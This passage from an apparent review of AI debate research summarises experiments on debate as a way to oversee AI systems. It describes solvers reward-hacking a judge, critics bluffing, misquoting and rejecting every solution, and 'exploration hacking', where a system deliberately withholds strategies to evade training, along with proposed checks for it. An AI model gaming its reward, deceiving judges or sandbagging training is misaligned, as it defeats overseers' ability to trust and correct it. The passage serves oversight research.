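The second and third rows show no significant effect. Simpler instructions halved the gain in the first row, to 7.3 points. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

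In the programming tasks, the critic's usefulness depended on whether it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and on whether the judge checked what it said. The critic's advantage in solving problems doesn't explain the pattern, because that advantage is larger in the third row than in the first, yet the critic was useless in the third. If a critic gives an input on which the program fails, for example, the judge can prove the program wrong by working through that input. A judge who only notes that the critic disagrees is left with an unverified claim. In the two pairs with no gain, judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken.

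Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the first criticism.

### When judges already have an opinion

The judges of the science fiction debates knew nothing about the stories beforehand, but people who judge claims about the real world often start with a view that may be wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after reading an AI debate. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser who was right half the time lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges given human-like personas reached 78.5% with debate.

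*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, with 507 decisions by people across five experiments. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three short turns each. They had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations.

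| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but judges' accuracy rose only from below chance to somewhat above it. The people who heard a single adviser started ten points higher, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim not covered in the debate. These people's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not significant, so it is unclear whether the correction extended beyond the debated claim.

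Accuracy rose from 45.8% for individual human judges to 65.3% for groups of people whose votes were weighted. The same kinds of arrangement did not significantly help groups of AI judges. In groups of similar AI judges, lone judges with the right answer changed their answers more often than lone judges with the wrong answer, even when the judges who were right had been more confident.

### Training debaters to win

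Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama model by having it debate copies of itself about the hidden stories. As the model got better at winning, an AI judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training a single adviser to persuade produced no such gain. The judge had been trained to be only as confident as its accuracy justified, so the result doesn't depend on the gullibility that affected the earlier comparison.

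The debaters in that experiment still had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the training that made the judge more accurate also gave the model practice at arguing for falsehoods. To find out whether debate improves a system's own answers, researchers have to let the system choose which answer to defend.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team, applies debate training to mathematics problems. A model writes a solution, and the same model in a second role criticises it. A weaker model then judges the solution eight times. The solver receives r, the share of verdicts that accept the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

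Without a critic, the solver soon learned to get wrong solutions past the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
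| Direct reward for right answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The fact that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critics did not become honest. Some had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often conceded. Later they rarely did, because a critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, whether or not it is correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics often bluffed and sometimes misquoted the solutions they were attacking. A check like the one in the hidden-passage experiments would catch a misquotation. The researchers also had to limit the length of criticisms because critics otherwise won almost every debate, though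 a short criticism may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to argue that every solution was wrong. The solver still had an incentive to give its best answer, since the judge was somewhat more likely to accept it. The researchers attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, which gave it the last word and no incentive to be honest. One remedy they suggest is to penalise the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, which resembles the penalty for false accusations in the section on imperfect exposure.

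A solver may become more accurate by learning more mathematics, without becoming more honest. Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing honesty by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak. By the end, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems. This also happened without a critic, so debate accounts for only part of the improvement. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test and leave the harder case of a model that has learned to mislead for later work.

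Competition between debaters may also matter less than the extra reasoning that comes with it. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) simulated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning added little. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rewarding models for beating an opponent produced no net gain over training without competition. It also cites earlier work in which much of the apparent benefit of reasoning methods came from adding steps or taking more samples.

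### How close training gets to an equilibrium

In prover-estimator debate, one debater splits its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This method has stronger guarantees than the debates above. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small Llama models, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, to debate this way. They used questions from QuALITY, but both debaters and the final judge had access to the text the answers came from. The judge was a larger AI model that checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

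The estimator learned from the correct verdict on each smaller claim, while the prover earned rewards for finding claims that the estimator had misjudged. Neither improved much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did little better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate with the middle-sized model, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%, and the prover's smaller claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support.

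Guan and Hou describe the outcome as a collapse into uninformative equilibria, but their measurements support a weaker conclusion. They tracked how far the smallest prover had moved from its starting model, and the distance hardly changed. A debater that has barely learned anything has not settled into an equilibrium. The experiment is therefore relevant to the first claim of the safety case but provides little evidence about the second. Guan and Hou say that it doesn't refute the protocol. They kept debates short and planted no hidden flaws, so they did not test obfuscated arguments. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, though they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes.

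The mathematics debaters made more progress. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of the solver and critic from different stages of training against each other. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently. They saw no clear sign of the cycling that Irving and colleagues had worried about.

But debaters can stop improving without reaching an equilibrium. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the right answers to train the critic to judge whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from. A critic may therefore be able to recognise an error but unable to learn from the judge's verdicts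 how to convince the judge of it.

A capable system might also hold back on purpose. If a debater never tries a good counterargument, training can't reward it for using one, and its win rate may still look stable. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and their safety case requires evidence that it hasn't happened. They suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. Another idea is to have a trusted model attempt the same debates many times and use its best attempts to estimate how much the trained system should have explored. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to make such evidence robust.
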